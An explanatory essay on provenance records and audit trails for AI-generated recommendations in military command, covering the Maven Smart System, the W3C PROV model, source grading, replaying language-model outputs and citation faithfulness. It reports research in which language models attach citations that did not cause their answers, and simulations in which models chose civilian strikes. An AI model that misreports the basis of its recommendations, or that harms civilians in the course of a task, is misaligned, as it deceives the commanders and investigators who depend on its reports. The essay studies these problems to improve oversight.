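# Provenance and audit trails for AI recommendations in military command

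## The machine-generated picture and what it means to trust it

A common operational picture is a display that gives several headquarters the same view of a military situation. For much of the twentieth century it was a paper map, on which staff officers moved pins as reports came in by radio and telephone. Today it is usually a digital map, and software fills in much of it. The result is a *machine-generated picture*, meaning a map, list or summary of a military situation that software builds from many sources and shows to a commander. The same software may also produce a *recommendation*, which proposes a judgement or an action, such as a target, a priority or a plan.

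When people moved the pins on the map, someone in the room generally knew why each pin was there, but when software produces the picture, there may be no such person. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes staffs whose job shifts from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging the risks and deciding how to act. They need another reason to believe what is on the screen, and a common proposal is that records should provide it.

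### How software builds the picture

Suppose a missile launcher stops beside a road at night. A drone films it at 02:10. A listening station picks up a short radio transmission from somewhere within a kilometre of the spot, and at 02:40 a radar satellite passes over and detects a large metal object. Headquarters has three reports in three formats, each with its own time and margin of error.

A computer-vision model, which is software that learns from labelled images to find objects in new ones, marks the part of the video frame that looks like a vehicle and labels it a launcher. Other software compares the positions, times and types in the reports to work out whether they concern one object or several. If it wrongly merges reports of two launchers, one disappears from the map, and if it fails to merge reports of the same launcher, the commander sees a second one that does not exist. The software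 then ranks the launcher against everything else on the map and may propose an aircraft to strike it. By the time a dot appears on the map, the software has determined where the object is, what it is, whether anyone has already reported it and how much it matters, but the dot shows very little of this.

Armed forces have used programs for parts of this work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program applies a fixed rule, so the same input always produces the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn against the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which in some cases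 it seems to weaken.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage. In the podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a former Pentagon official and a journalist who wrote a history of the programme recount how its first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, came to want a larger system, a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot to take its coordinate and target it.

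US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven Smart System in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Industry sources say the number has risen a good deal since. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, adds troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

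The user sees a map. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a live video feed, a yellow box appears around it, and the user can confirm or reject the label. In the department's public demonstrations, the user then selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target, and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks them. Still, when a person chooses from a ranked list, the software has determined the options.

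The role of language models in Maven is less clear. CSIS, working partly from unpublished Palantir documents, lists tools that answer questions about files a user uploads, let staff build their own assistants, and help officials apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A former technology chief of the programme says the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and spot patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the language model more narrowly, as an interface that ties other components together and does not directly recommend targets. Both accounts can be right, because a proposed course of action is a recommendation even if it names no target. A model that only summarises may still write the paragraph in which a commander first reads about a target.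 Much of the public evidence consists of company documents, demonstrations and interviews, which show what the tools can do but give little indication of how often staff use them, or for what.

The models behind the screen have also changed. Anthropic's Claude filled this role until the company and the Pentagon fell out over the limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Sankar's statement in October that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, and that the users who build applications choose among them. Two similar-looking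 summaries, one from the spring and one from the autumn, may therefore come from different models.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly from a little over 20,000 in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel across its commands. NATO allies use the system too, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that it is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting.

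The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, an average of one every four minutes. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took fifty people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. On those figures, the planning time per strike has fallen from about half a working day to fourteen seconds, which is too short to read a long file. However, Sankar's company sells the software, and his figure may not include the time that intelligence staff and lawyers spend on checks.

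### Trust and reliance

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of military command from a London defence institute, defines trust in a machine as positive expectations about how it will behave, without assuming that it has motives. The study adds that trust involves vulnerability, so it applies only where something can go wrong. Some writers would not use the word for machines at all, because a machine has no intentions and so cannot betray anyone. In the study's sense, an artillery commander trusts the picture if the commander expects its launcher labels to be right and would risk a mission on them.

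Reliance is acting on a machine's output. A watch officer who orders a strike because the screen shows a launcher relies on the screen, whether or not the officer trusts it. Officers' behaviour often doesn't match their trust. An officer with serious doubts may act anyway because the launcher will drive off in ten minutes, and one who believes every label may hold fire because the rules require a second source. A survey that finds high trust among officers therefore does not establish what they will do on duty. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take no action when the system gives none, despite other available evidence, is a fault of reliance.

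A commander should want *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Bateman and Manson recount that when a US targeting cell began using Maven in the war in Ukraine in February 2022, its models were poorly adapted to the country, to snow and to tanks, so the team collected new images and had the models retrained overnight. An officer with calibrated trust would have given the labels little weight in the first weeks, more as they improved, and less again when the season changed.

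Calibration needs feedback, and some outputs give very little. Pfaff points out that if a model labels something a tank, an operator can go back to the sensor data and look. Nobody can check a plan that way, because a plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed because of a chance correlation. Machines now help to produce plans. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a training rotation in which a staff with AI tools wrote three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most staffs manage. The exercise can show that the orders were complete and on time, but not whether different orders would have worked better. Records are appealing partly because a commander who cannot learn from outcomes can at least ask what a plan rests on, though a plan based on sound sources may still be badly reasoned.

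### The records

The launcher by the road can serve to explain the remaining terms.

A *provenance record* is data that shows where an item came from, when it was observed, and who or what changed it. For the dot on the map, it would list the drone, the time of the film (02:10), the model that applied the label, the merge with the satellite report, and the analyst who corrected "truck" to "launcher".

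A *workflow record* is a log of who or what did each step of a process, when, using which version of the information, and with what result. One entry might record that a military lawyer reviewed the proposed strike at 03:05, using the second version of the estimate of civilian harm, and raised no objection. If someone revised that estimate at 03:10, the entry shows that the lawyer reviewed the strike without the new figures. Even a perfect provenance record of the dot could leave this out, because it tracks the information and not what people do with it.

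A *handoff* is the passing of information or responsibility from one person, team or machine to another. Targeting involves many handoffs. In the process Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, an intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, a plans staff turns the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues orders to units. One handoff occurs when the intelligence directorate passes the launcher, as a target, to the weapons specialist. Maven puts several of these stages on one screen, which can make a handoff hard to notice because responsibility moves without a document changing hands.

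In an *audit*, someone who did not make the decision examines the records. For example, an inspector might compare the strike order with the drone footage a month later.

### The commander and the investigator

These records serve two people with different needs. The commander has to decide now and can use only a few facts: how old the sighting is, whether the reports behind it are independent of one another, whether a person has looked at the film, and what remains in doubt. Anything more takes attention from the rest of the battle.

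The investigator comes later, has weeks, and wants the full record, including the options that the staff rejected and proof that nobody has altered the files. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of laboratory computing, which faces a similar problem, lists what may be needed to explain a model's decision: the model's version, the exact input, the settings at the time, any estimate of uncertainty, the rule that turned the output into an action, and the action. An investigator may be unable to explain a strike without the model's settings, even though no commander will read them beforehand.

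The investigator's purpose also differs from the commander's. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes accountability in terms of identifiable actors, a body that can question them, and possible consequences, with records to make actions traceable. All of this can work well without giving the commander any evidence about whether the dot is a launcher. Records may help the commander indirectly, since people who expect an inspection may take more care, but that relies on an assumption about the staff's habits and provides no information about the particular case.

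The obvious engineering solution is to keep the full record and show the commander a summary. Someone, or some program, then has to decide what the summary leaves out, and the commander has to trust that choice without checking it. Investigators also need a record of what the summary showed, because they can't explain a decision without knowing what was on the screen when the commander made it.

### The proposal

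Under the proposal examined here, a commander should trust a recommendation only if each item it is based on can be traced to its sources, each step of the work is recorded, and an outsider can audit each handoff.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) sets out perhaps the most direct military version of a provenance and audit system. Data enter through controlled channels with tags that give their origin, and models return analysis but never executable commands. Software checks the output against set limits, human reviewers inspect it at fixed points, and only authorised people can turn it into a decision. Full logs support later audit and investigation. The design is mainly meant to keep the step from analysis to action under the state's authority and not inside a supplier's model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that states and suppliers do fight over this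 kind of control.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) focuses on accidents. It calls for a single recoverable chain from a user's request, through the data and the model's steps, to human approval and the final action. For robots and drones, it also calls for logs that reveal tampering, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Makers of road vehicles already work under similar rules. The paper predicts that other fields will get such rules only after a disaster unless engineers write a standard first.

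A third line of argument comes from research on accountability. Singh, Cobbe and Norval coined the term "decision provenance" for tracing a decision's inputs and effects across every connected system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) sums up their case that inspecting the model is not enough, because data cross technical and organisational boundaries before and after they reach it. Military targeting fits that description closely, since one agency may supply the target data and a company the model, while a separate command makes the decision.

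These are good reasons to keep records, but they matter mostly to investigators and states. The proposal would also make records a condition of the commander's trust. A commander who took that literally would have to set aside a correct warning that arrived with no record of where it came from. It is also easy to treat a complete record as sufficient for trust, when the proposal only makes it necessary. Even a flawless record can lead back to an out-of-date source, as apparently happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

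Balis and O'Neill object more broadly that sound data and interpretable models matter but are not enough for trust, which also depends on how a headquarters is organised and whether its people have the training and experience to challenge the machine. If they are right, a provenance record is of little use to a staff officer who has no time to open it or no authority to halt a strike over what it contains.

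## Recording where each item in the picture came from

A provenance record needs a fixed structure that every system writes in the same way. Suppose a map lists a river bridge as passable, with the note "confirmed by engineers". That might satisfy a staff officer for the moment, but software cannot search such notes to find everything that depends on the engineers' work, and another headquarters may not know which engineers confirmed it.

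### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a structure for provenance records. Systems with different internal formats can use it to exchange these records. Its three basic types are entities, activities and agents.

An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a film, a report, a map entry or a plan. If those aspects change, the result is a new entity. In the standard's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may count as two entities. So if an engineer changes the map entry from "passable" to "closed", the corrected entry is a new entity, and a plan that used the old entry stays linked to that entry.

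An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. A drone flight and an engineer's study of the film are both activities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or software. One agent can act on behalf of another, so a record can link a corporal's report to the corporal's regiment.

Links join these items. An activity *used* an entity if it drew on that entity, and an entity *was generated by* the activity that produced it. An entity *was derived from* an earlier one that influenced it, and *was attributed to* the agent responsible for it. The diagrams in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) show these links as arrows pointing back in time, for example from a newspaper's chart to the government data behind it.

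Here is how the bridge might look. At 08:00 on Monday, a drone films it. At 11:00 Captain Rossi, an engineer, compares the film with a pre-war survey of the bridge's strength and writes an assessment that it can carry 40-tonne vehicles. At 11:30, the map software turns the assessment into an entry reading "passable", and on Tuesday a planning tool routes a convoy across the bridge. In simplified form, the graph contains these links:

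| Later item | Link | Earlier item or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Film | was generated by | Drone flight, Monday 08:00 |
| Rossi's desk study, Monday 11:00 | used | Film |
| Rossi's desk study, Monday 11:00 | used | Pre-war survey |
| Assessment | was generated by | Rossi's desk study |
| Assessment | was attributed to | Captain Rossi |
| Assessment | was derived from | Film and pre-war survey |
| Map entry "passable" | was derived from | Assessment |
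| Convoy route | was derived from | Map entry "passable" |

A *backward query* finds the sources an item was derived from. The software starts at the convoy route and follows the "was derived from" links to the map entry, the assessment, and finally the film and the survey. The officer learns that the route depends on one film and one old document, that nobody has stood on the bridge, and that Captain Rossi is the person to call.

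A *forward query* follows the arrows in reverse to find what must be rechecked if a source is wrong. Suppose the drone unit discovers that, because of a navigation error, the film shows a different bridge three kilometres upstream. Starting from the film, the software finds the assessment, the map entry and the convoy route, but not the survey, which never depended on the film. Some of these items may still be correct. For example, Rossi may reach the same conclusion from a film of the right bridge.

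Both queries depend on someone having recorded the derivations correctly, which is harder than it sounds. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the artist used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, Rossi may have opened a weather forecast during the desk study and ignored it. The standard does not set conditions for when a derivation exists, so each system needs its own rule. If the software treats every opened file as a source, forward queries will produce many false alarms. If Rossi has to declare the sources, any forgotten source will be missing from the graph, and if that source turns out to be wrong, a forward query will miss the assessment without warning.

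### Correcting a plan already issued

Like military headquarters, emergency services must work with conflicting reports and scarce teams, and act before the facts are settled. Naja, Moreau and Rogers, in *Provenance of Decisions in Emergency Response Environments*, point out that if a system does not document how it made its decisions, nobody can review its reasons or check that it followed policy. That matters mainly to investigators, but a later prototype, HAC-ER, used provenance during the operation itself.

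Ramchurn et al. built HAC-ER around a scenario based on the Haiti earthquake. Members of the public send in reports, and software groups reports that seem to concern the same place into a possible target. A commander in charge of drones checks the target, and a planning program then proposes which responders to send. A second commander and the responders confirm the plan. At each step, the component responsible records its inputs and the people or programs involved, then sends that record to a common store.

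In the worked example, the drone commander marked a target as damaged infrastructure. The planning program turned it into a task for a medic and a transporter, who accepted, and the plan took effect. Someone then discovered that the target was really a water source and corrected the label, which created a new version of the target and invalidated the old one.

The store was set to notify a monitoring program of any such invalidation. When the notice came, the program ran a forward query and found three items that depended on the old target, including the confirmed plan. It sent the commander who had confirmed the plan an alert with a list of the affected items and their history. In tests, these alerts arrived less than a minute after the change. The program did not cancel the plan, which seems sensible because it could not determine whether a medic was still needed there.

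The example shows that provenance can help a commander as well as an investigator. The software checks the links and interrupts the commander only when an assumption has failed, so the commander does not have to read a file before every decision. In a military headquarters, the same mechanism could remove the bridge from a dozen convoy plans, or at least warn the twelve people who approved them.

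HAC-ER's developers controlled every component, and all the components reported to one store. A real headquarters would lack these advantages. The design may also leave a gap, because components report an activity only when it is complete, while the monitoring program searches when an invalidation arrives. A planner who is still working from a copy of the old target at that moment might finish the plan afterwards without triggering an alert. To close the gap, the system would also have to check each new plan for inputs already withdrawn.

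The tests measured how quickly alerts arrived, not whether they improved commanders' decisions. Emergency responders told Ramchurn et al. that tracking provenance made them more confident in information from the public, but this is evidence only about trust. Experiments on users have tested the effect of provenance displays more directly.

Military systems such as AIM could use similar records. An international team demonstrated this command-and-control system at the Autonomous Warrior trial in Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018. With AIM, one operator can supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles, a job that traditionally needs teams of operators. When several AI components contribute to one plan, the provenance graph gives software a common basis for explaining the result, even if each component works differently inside. Such an explanation can identify the component that chose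 a route and the data it received, but not why the component preferred that route, which depends on the model.

### Grading the source and the report

The graph shows that the assessment came from Captain Rossi, but not whether Rossi is usually right. Intelligence services have long used grades to record this. Under the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO adopted, an officer gives the source a letter for reliability and the report a number for credibility.

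Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces NATO's 2003 wording for rating reports, which uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the report's likely truth. The letters run from A, for a "tried and trusted" source, through B, "usually reliable", to E, "unreliable". F means that the officer cannot judge the source's reliability. The numbers run from 1, for a report that other sources confirm, to 5, for an improbable one, and 6 means that the officer cannot judge the report's truth. A B2 report is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source.

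Keeping the two grades separate lets a reader see whether the source or the information is in doubt. A trusted informant may pass on a rumour that contradicts everything else, which would merit an A5, while a habitual liar may report something that three other people saw, which would merit an E1. If the officer could give only one grade, both reports might end up in the middle of the scale.

Officers find it hard to rate the source and the report separately. They mostly give matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and seem to let their opinion of the source determine their opinion of the report. Readers have trouble with the grades too. In a 1975 experiment, Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains were separately asked to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, these probabilities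 contradicted the captain's earlier choice or did not favor either camp.

Kelly et al. tested whether people give the same answer twice when rating how accurate and informative graded information seems and how likely they would be to use it. The participants were 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts in one experiment and non-experts in another. They were more consistent when both grades were high or both low than when one was high and the other low. This is a problem for the code, because two separate grades are most useful when they differ. A provenance record can help a little by keeping the reasons beside the grades. For example, "E1: source has lied before; two patrols saw the same thing" takes a few seconds to read and leaves less to interpret.

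The code also fits software badly. An A or a B reflects a source's track record, and a newly installed vision model has none in the theatre where it is working. Its grade should be F until someone has compared its labels with what was really there. If the map copies the drone's B onto the model's label, the label carries a grade based on the drone's record rather than the model's.

### Counting one source twice

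A credibility grade of 1 requires confirmation from another source, so the officer who assigns it has to know that the sources are separate. Wrongly treating them as separate can change a decision.

Suppose that after heavy rain, an engineer puts the probability that the bridge is passable at 0.2. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A liaison officer and an aid agency each report that it is passable. If each report is four times as likely to arrive when the bridge is passable as when it is not, then each report, taken alone, multiplies the odds by 4.

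If the two reports are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 4/5, or 0.8.

If the liaison officer and the aid agency both repeated what the same police officer told them, the second report adds no evidence, because once the first has arrived, the second would arrive whether or not the bridge was passable. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1. The odds are 0.25 × 4 × 1 = 1, and the probability is 0.5. A commander who requires a probability of 0.75 before sending a convoy would send it if the reports were independent and hold it if they shared a source, although the two messages on the screen are the same in both cases. Counting three copies of the police officer's account as independent reports would raise the probability to 0.94.

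Many real cases lie between these two. Two analysts who study the same film separately may catch each other's mistakes in reading it, but neither will notice that the drone filmed the wrong bridge. The second analyst's report therefore adds some evidence, but less than a fresh observation would. If it doubles the odds, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

A provenance graph can expose the copying. The software traces each report back through the graph, and if both lead to the police officer's statement, it can flag the overlap before anyone counts them as independent evidence. In the related case where decision makers receive the same piece of knowledge from several sources, W3C suggests that they also check the provenance of the provenance, meaning who wrote each record and when. The standard lets a system package a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own history. This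 would help if, say, the aid agency's record of its source turned out to be the liaison officer's guess.

However, the search can only find a shared source that both records include. HAC-ER traced a plan back to the public's original reports and the people who sent them, but if two of those people had heard the same rumour on the radio, the graph would still show two separate reporters. The search can also find a shared source that doesn't matter. Two reports may take the bridge's name from the same base map and still be independent evidence of whether it is standing. Software can find the overlap, but someone has to judge how much error the reports share. This is harder when one vision model labels two different films, because the films are separate observations but the model may make the same mistake in both.

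### When someone last looked

The bridge may have been passable when the drone filmed it but may now be under water. To notice this, an officer needs the time of observation, which software often makes harder to find than later, less useful times.

In the example, the drone filmed at 08:00 on Monday and the map entry appeared at 11:30. Suppose the river floods on Wednesday night. On Thursday, a clerk checks that the entry's coordinates are in the right format and saves it, and the screen now reads "updated Thursday". The label is true, but an officer will probably assume that someone has seen the bridge since the flood. If the map sorts entries by date of update, this one may rank above a patrol's report from Wednesday evening that the water was rising.

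Using the PROV model does not prevent this by itself. The standard defines an entity's generation time as the moment when it was complete, which for the map entry is Monday at 11:30. The time of observation belongs to the drone flight, three links further back, so a graph that begins with the database entry will not contain it. Times are also optional in the standard, so a record can comply without including any. A military system therefore needs its own rule requiring every item to carry the time of the observation behind it, separately from the times of entry and review. A review should also state what the reviewer examined, because a clerk's check of the format is very different from an engineer's viewing of a new film.

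Age alone is a poor guide to whether an item is still accurate. The pre-war survey may be ten years old and still correct about the bridge's foundations, while the drone's film was useless after three days. A mobile launcher's position may be out of date within minutes. If the map coloured every item by the age of its oldest source, the survey would make the bridge look out of date even on the morning the drone filmed it. The system needs an expected lifetime for each type of fact and an alert when it runs out, and the lifetime should shorten when heavy rain or shelling begins.

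HAC-ER would not have sent an alert about the flood, because its monitoring program acted only after someone declared an item wrong. If conditions change and no one checks, the program has no correction to pass on. An expiry time at least prompts someone to check again.

### Where the records break

All of this assumes that the links exist, and the weakest point is often manual entry. If a patrol radios that the bridge is passable and a watchkeeper types it into the map, the record begins with the watchkeeper unless that person also enters the patrol's name, the time and whether anyone crossed. The watchkeeper may do so in a quiet hour, but during an attack will probably enter only what the software requires. Ramchurn et al. found that emergency responders dislike technology that adds to their work when the benefit is not immediate or goes to someone else in the organisation. Recording provenance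 fits that description, since the watchkeeper does the typing and a planner or investigator benefits.

Links also disappear when information moves between systems. In the running example in W3C's primer, a blogger traces a suspicious newspaper chart through the company that drew it to the government's data. The trace works because each organisation published its records and used identifiers that the others could refer to. Military databases often lack such records and identifiers. One system may list the bridge by number and another by grid reference, and the PROV model can join the two descriptions only after a person or program has recognised that they refer to the same bridge. An officer who copies the map into a slide breaks the link entirely. Corrections made in one system then don't reach the next, as seems to have happened between the unlinked databases behind the Minab strike.

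In coalitions, secrecy adds to the technical problem. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation among European armies, reports that national "need-to-know" rules and incompatible systems fragmented intelligence early in NATO's mission in Afghanistan. Contributors often worked on separate networks. A provenance record can make sharing harder still, because it lists the sources that a state most wants to protect. HAC-ER's users liked that several organisations could contribute, but noted that some of the information had to stay restricted.

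One partial solution is for a record to refer to a secret report by an identifier without including its content, as one of W3C's examples does with restricted documents. An ally who sees the same identifier behind two reports would then know not to double-count them, without learning who the informant is. But an identifier that recurs often enough can reveal a pattern, such as one informant always reporting from the same town. If an agency prevents this by giving the informant a new identifier each time, the ally can no longer detect the double counting.

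Poor networks cause a different kind of failure, in which a correct record exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. The disaster experts who tried HAC-ER objected to its reliance on mobile connections, and some preferred to note every step on a paper map because the paper would survive. A brigade under radio jamming has at least as much reason to worry about relying on a connection. Its screen may show the bridge as passable for hours after headquarters has corrected the entry, and when the connection returns, the two sets of records may conflict. Displaying the time of the last successful update would at least warn the brigade that it could be missing corrections.

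The links take up far less storage than the recordings they point to. A single video stream of five megabits per second fills 54 gigabytes a day, so a force with a hundred drones in the air would collect more than five terabytes a day. At some point, someone deletes the films. The graph still lists the film of the bridge as a source, but an officer who follows the link finds nothing. The system can keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, to show whether a surviving copy matches the original. But nobody can reconstruct a deleted film from its fingerprint, so the force has to choose which films to save before it knows which decisions an investigator will question.

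Finally, a complete record can still lead to a false conclusion. An enemy might repair the bridge's surface with painted boards and leave the supports broken. The drone films the boards, Rossi assesses them, and every link in the graph is accurate. Tamper-proof storage would not help, because nobody tampered with the file. Information from the public is even easier to fake, and HAC-ER's users valued it less when someone could manipulate it. The system let them set a trust level for each type of source in advance, but they could not tell how to choose it. Ramchurn et al. suggest using verified reports from past disasters to set it. That would help with honest mistakes, but an enemy who learns which sources the system trusts most has a reason to target those first.

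## Tracing a recommendation through an AI model

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model for targets whose loss would slow the enemy's rocket fire. A search program gives the model forty documents, and the model answers, "Strike the grain warehouse at Orlo, which stores rockets (document 12)." Document 12 is a cable from an informant's handler. The handler wrote that rockets may have arrived at the warehouse on Sunday, according to two lorry drivers, and marked the report "unconfirmed".

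In the PROV model, all this is one activity that used forty entities and generated one. The record is accurate, but it leaves out how the model got from the documents to the warehouse. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and combines them with billions of *weights*, numbers fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every possible next word. It adds one word to the answer and repeats the calculation. An engineer could in principle save every intermediate number, but the file would contain no readable step where "may have arrived" became "stores". Researchers can identify some of the concepts active inside a model, but they are still far from being able to list the reasons for a recommendation.

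An investigator is left with a saved copy of what went into the calculation, which may be enough to rerun it, and whatever the model wrote about its sources and reasoning.

### What to save

| Item to save | Why it matters for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Model version | Another model might not have proposed the warehouse |
| Instructions | Standing text that the officer never sees, such as "always propose five targets", could explain a weak fifth target |
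| Snapshot of the input | The officer's question, the earlier conversation and the state of the map may all have changed since |
| Retrieved documents | The search program chose forty documents out of thousands, and a report of families sheltering in the warehouse may have ranked forty-first |
| Tool calls and their results | If another program returned the wrong distance to the nearest houses, the error did not start in the model |
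| Settings | They control how much chance enters the answer and how long the model reasons |
| Filters applied afterwards | Software may have cut a final sentence of caveats to fit the screen |

The model version can matter a great deal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, so the numbers are no guide to current ones. But a gap that wide means a log entry that says only "Maven" is not enough, because Maven offers models from several suppliers. Even a model's brand name may be too vague, because a supplier can update the model and keep the name.

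The entry "default settings" is similarly vague. Google Cloud's documentation lists medium reasoning as the default for Gemini 4 Carbon and high reasoning for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The log should record the actual values.

The log needs to include the document text that reached the model, which may be less than the search program found. These programs often cut documents into short passages and pass on only the best matches. If the word "unconfirmed" was in the cable's last line and the passage ended one line earlier, the model never received it. If the log only linked to the full cable, the investigator would see the warning and wrongly assume that the model had ignored it.

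### Why a replay may differ

Even with all of this saved, an investigator who runs the model again may get a different target. One reason is that most systems are designed to pick each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick less likely words. The investigator can set the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the most likely word, or reuse the original random numbers if the log contains them.

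Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

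The problem grows when the model works as a *software agent*, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, uses tools and may pass work to other agents. (PROV uses the word more broadly.) *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that each output becomes the input to the agent's next step, so variation behaves differently than in a single answer. Agents also choose which sources to query, and some keep a memory between sessions. An agent that queried a live database at 04:00 on Monday will get different results on Friday, so the replay has to give it the saved results and a copy of its memory from Monday. The model itself may also be gone, as Claude was from Maven by autumn 2026.

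A matching replay is good evidence that the log is complete, but it doesn't explain the recommendation. Repeated runs can tell us more, because they show how much the recommendation depended on chance. If the model recommends the warehouse in 19 runs out of 20, chance had little effect. If it does so in only 6, the officer might easily have seen a different target that morning.

### Access, support and cause

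When a model cites a cable as "document 12", the citation could mean that the model had access to the cable, that the cable supports the model's statement, or that the cable caused the model to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if all three are true.

The input log shows whether the model had access to the cable. A reader can open the cable to check whether it supports the model's claim, and in this case it supports only the weaker claim that rockets may have arrived. Neither the log nor the cable shows what led the model to make the claim. The model may have drawn on document 31, or it may have relied on a general association between warehouses and rockets that it learned in training, then attached the cable because its wording was close. Some systems always write the answer first and search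 for supporting documents afterwards, so, as Wallat and colleagues note, their citations cannot reflect how the answer came about. A buyer can ask a system's makers whether it works this way.

A commander might reasonably ignore what caused the model's recommendation, because whether the cable establishes that there were rockets in the warehouse doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. The cause matters when a source turns out to be unreliable. If the model relied on document 31 but cited document 12, a forward query from document 31 will miss the warehouse recommendation, just as it would miss an assessment whose source Captain Rossi forgot to declare. Linking the recommendation to all forty documents would prevent this but cause false alarms.

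An investigator can test whether a document influenced the recommendation by removing it and running the model again. If the warehouse appears in 18 of 20 runs with the cable and 5 of 20 without it, the cable raises the rate by 65 percentage points. Running the model twenty times without each of the forty documents takes 800 runs, which is feasible for an investigator but not for a commander. The test also fails when sources overlap. If document 31 repeats the drivers' story, removing either document alone may change little, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A provenance graph helps here by showing which documents to remove together.

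### Measuring citations

Most evaluations measure whether a cited source supports a statement, not whether the source caused the model to make it. *Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and *citation recall* is the share of all statements that have an accurate citation. If a target summary has ten statements and twelve citations, and nine of the citations are accurate and cover seven of the statements, precision is 9/12, or 75%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. Precision is best read alongside recall, because a model can raise its precision by citing only what is easy to support. It could cite three documents for the warehouse's location, which the officer already knew, and none for the rockets.

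Checking by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another model to test whether the source implies the statement. That model has to distinguish "may have arrived" from "stores", or it will count the Orlo citation as correct.

To test what caused a model's citations, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from the model's answer into a document it had not cited, then asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered document, the model had probably matched words rather than meaning. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they had no comparison to show how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway.

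Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. In one of their cases, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available. The effect of the pasted words is

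effect = P(cites the document with the words) − P(cites it without them).

On one set of questions, 52 of 371 citations moved to the altered document when it contained the pasted words, and none pointed there without them, an effect of 14 percentage points. On three other sets, the effect was 15, 9 and 3 points. The comparison matters most in a variant where the words were pasted into a document that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that document in 79% to 90% of cases with the words and in every case without them, so the high rate does not show that the words attracted citations.

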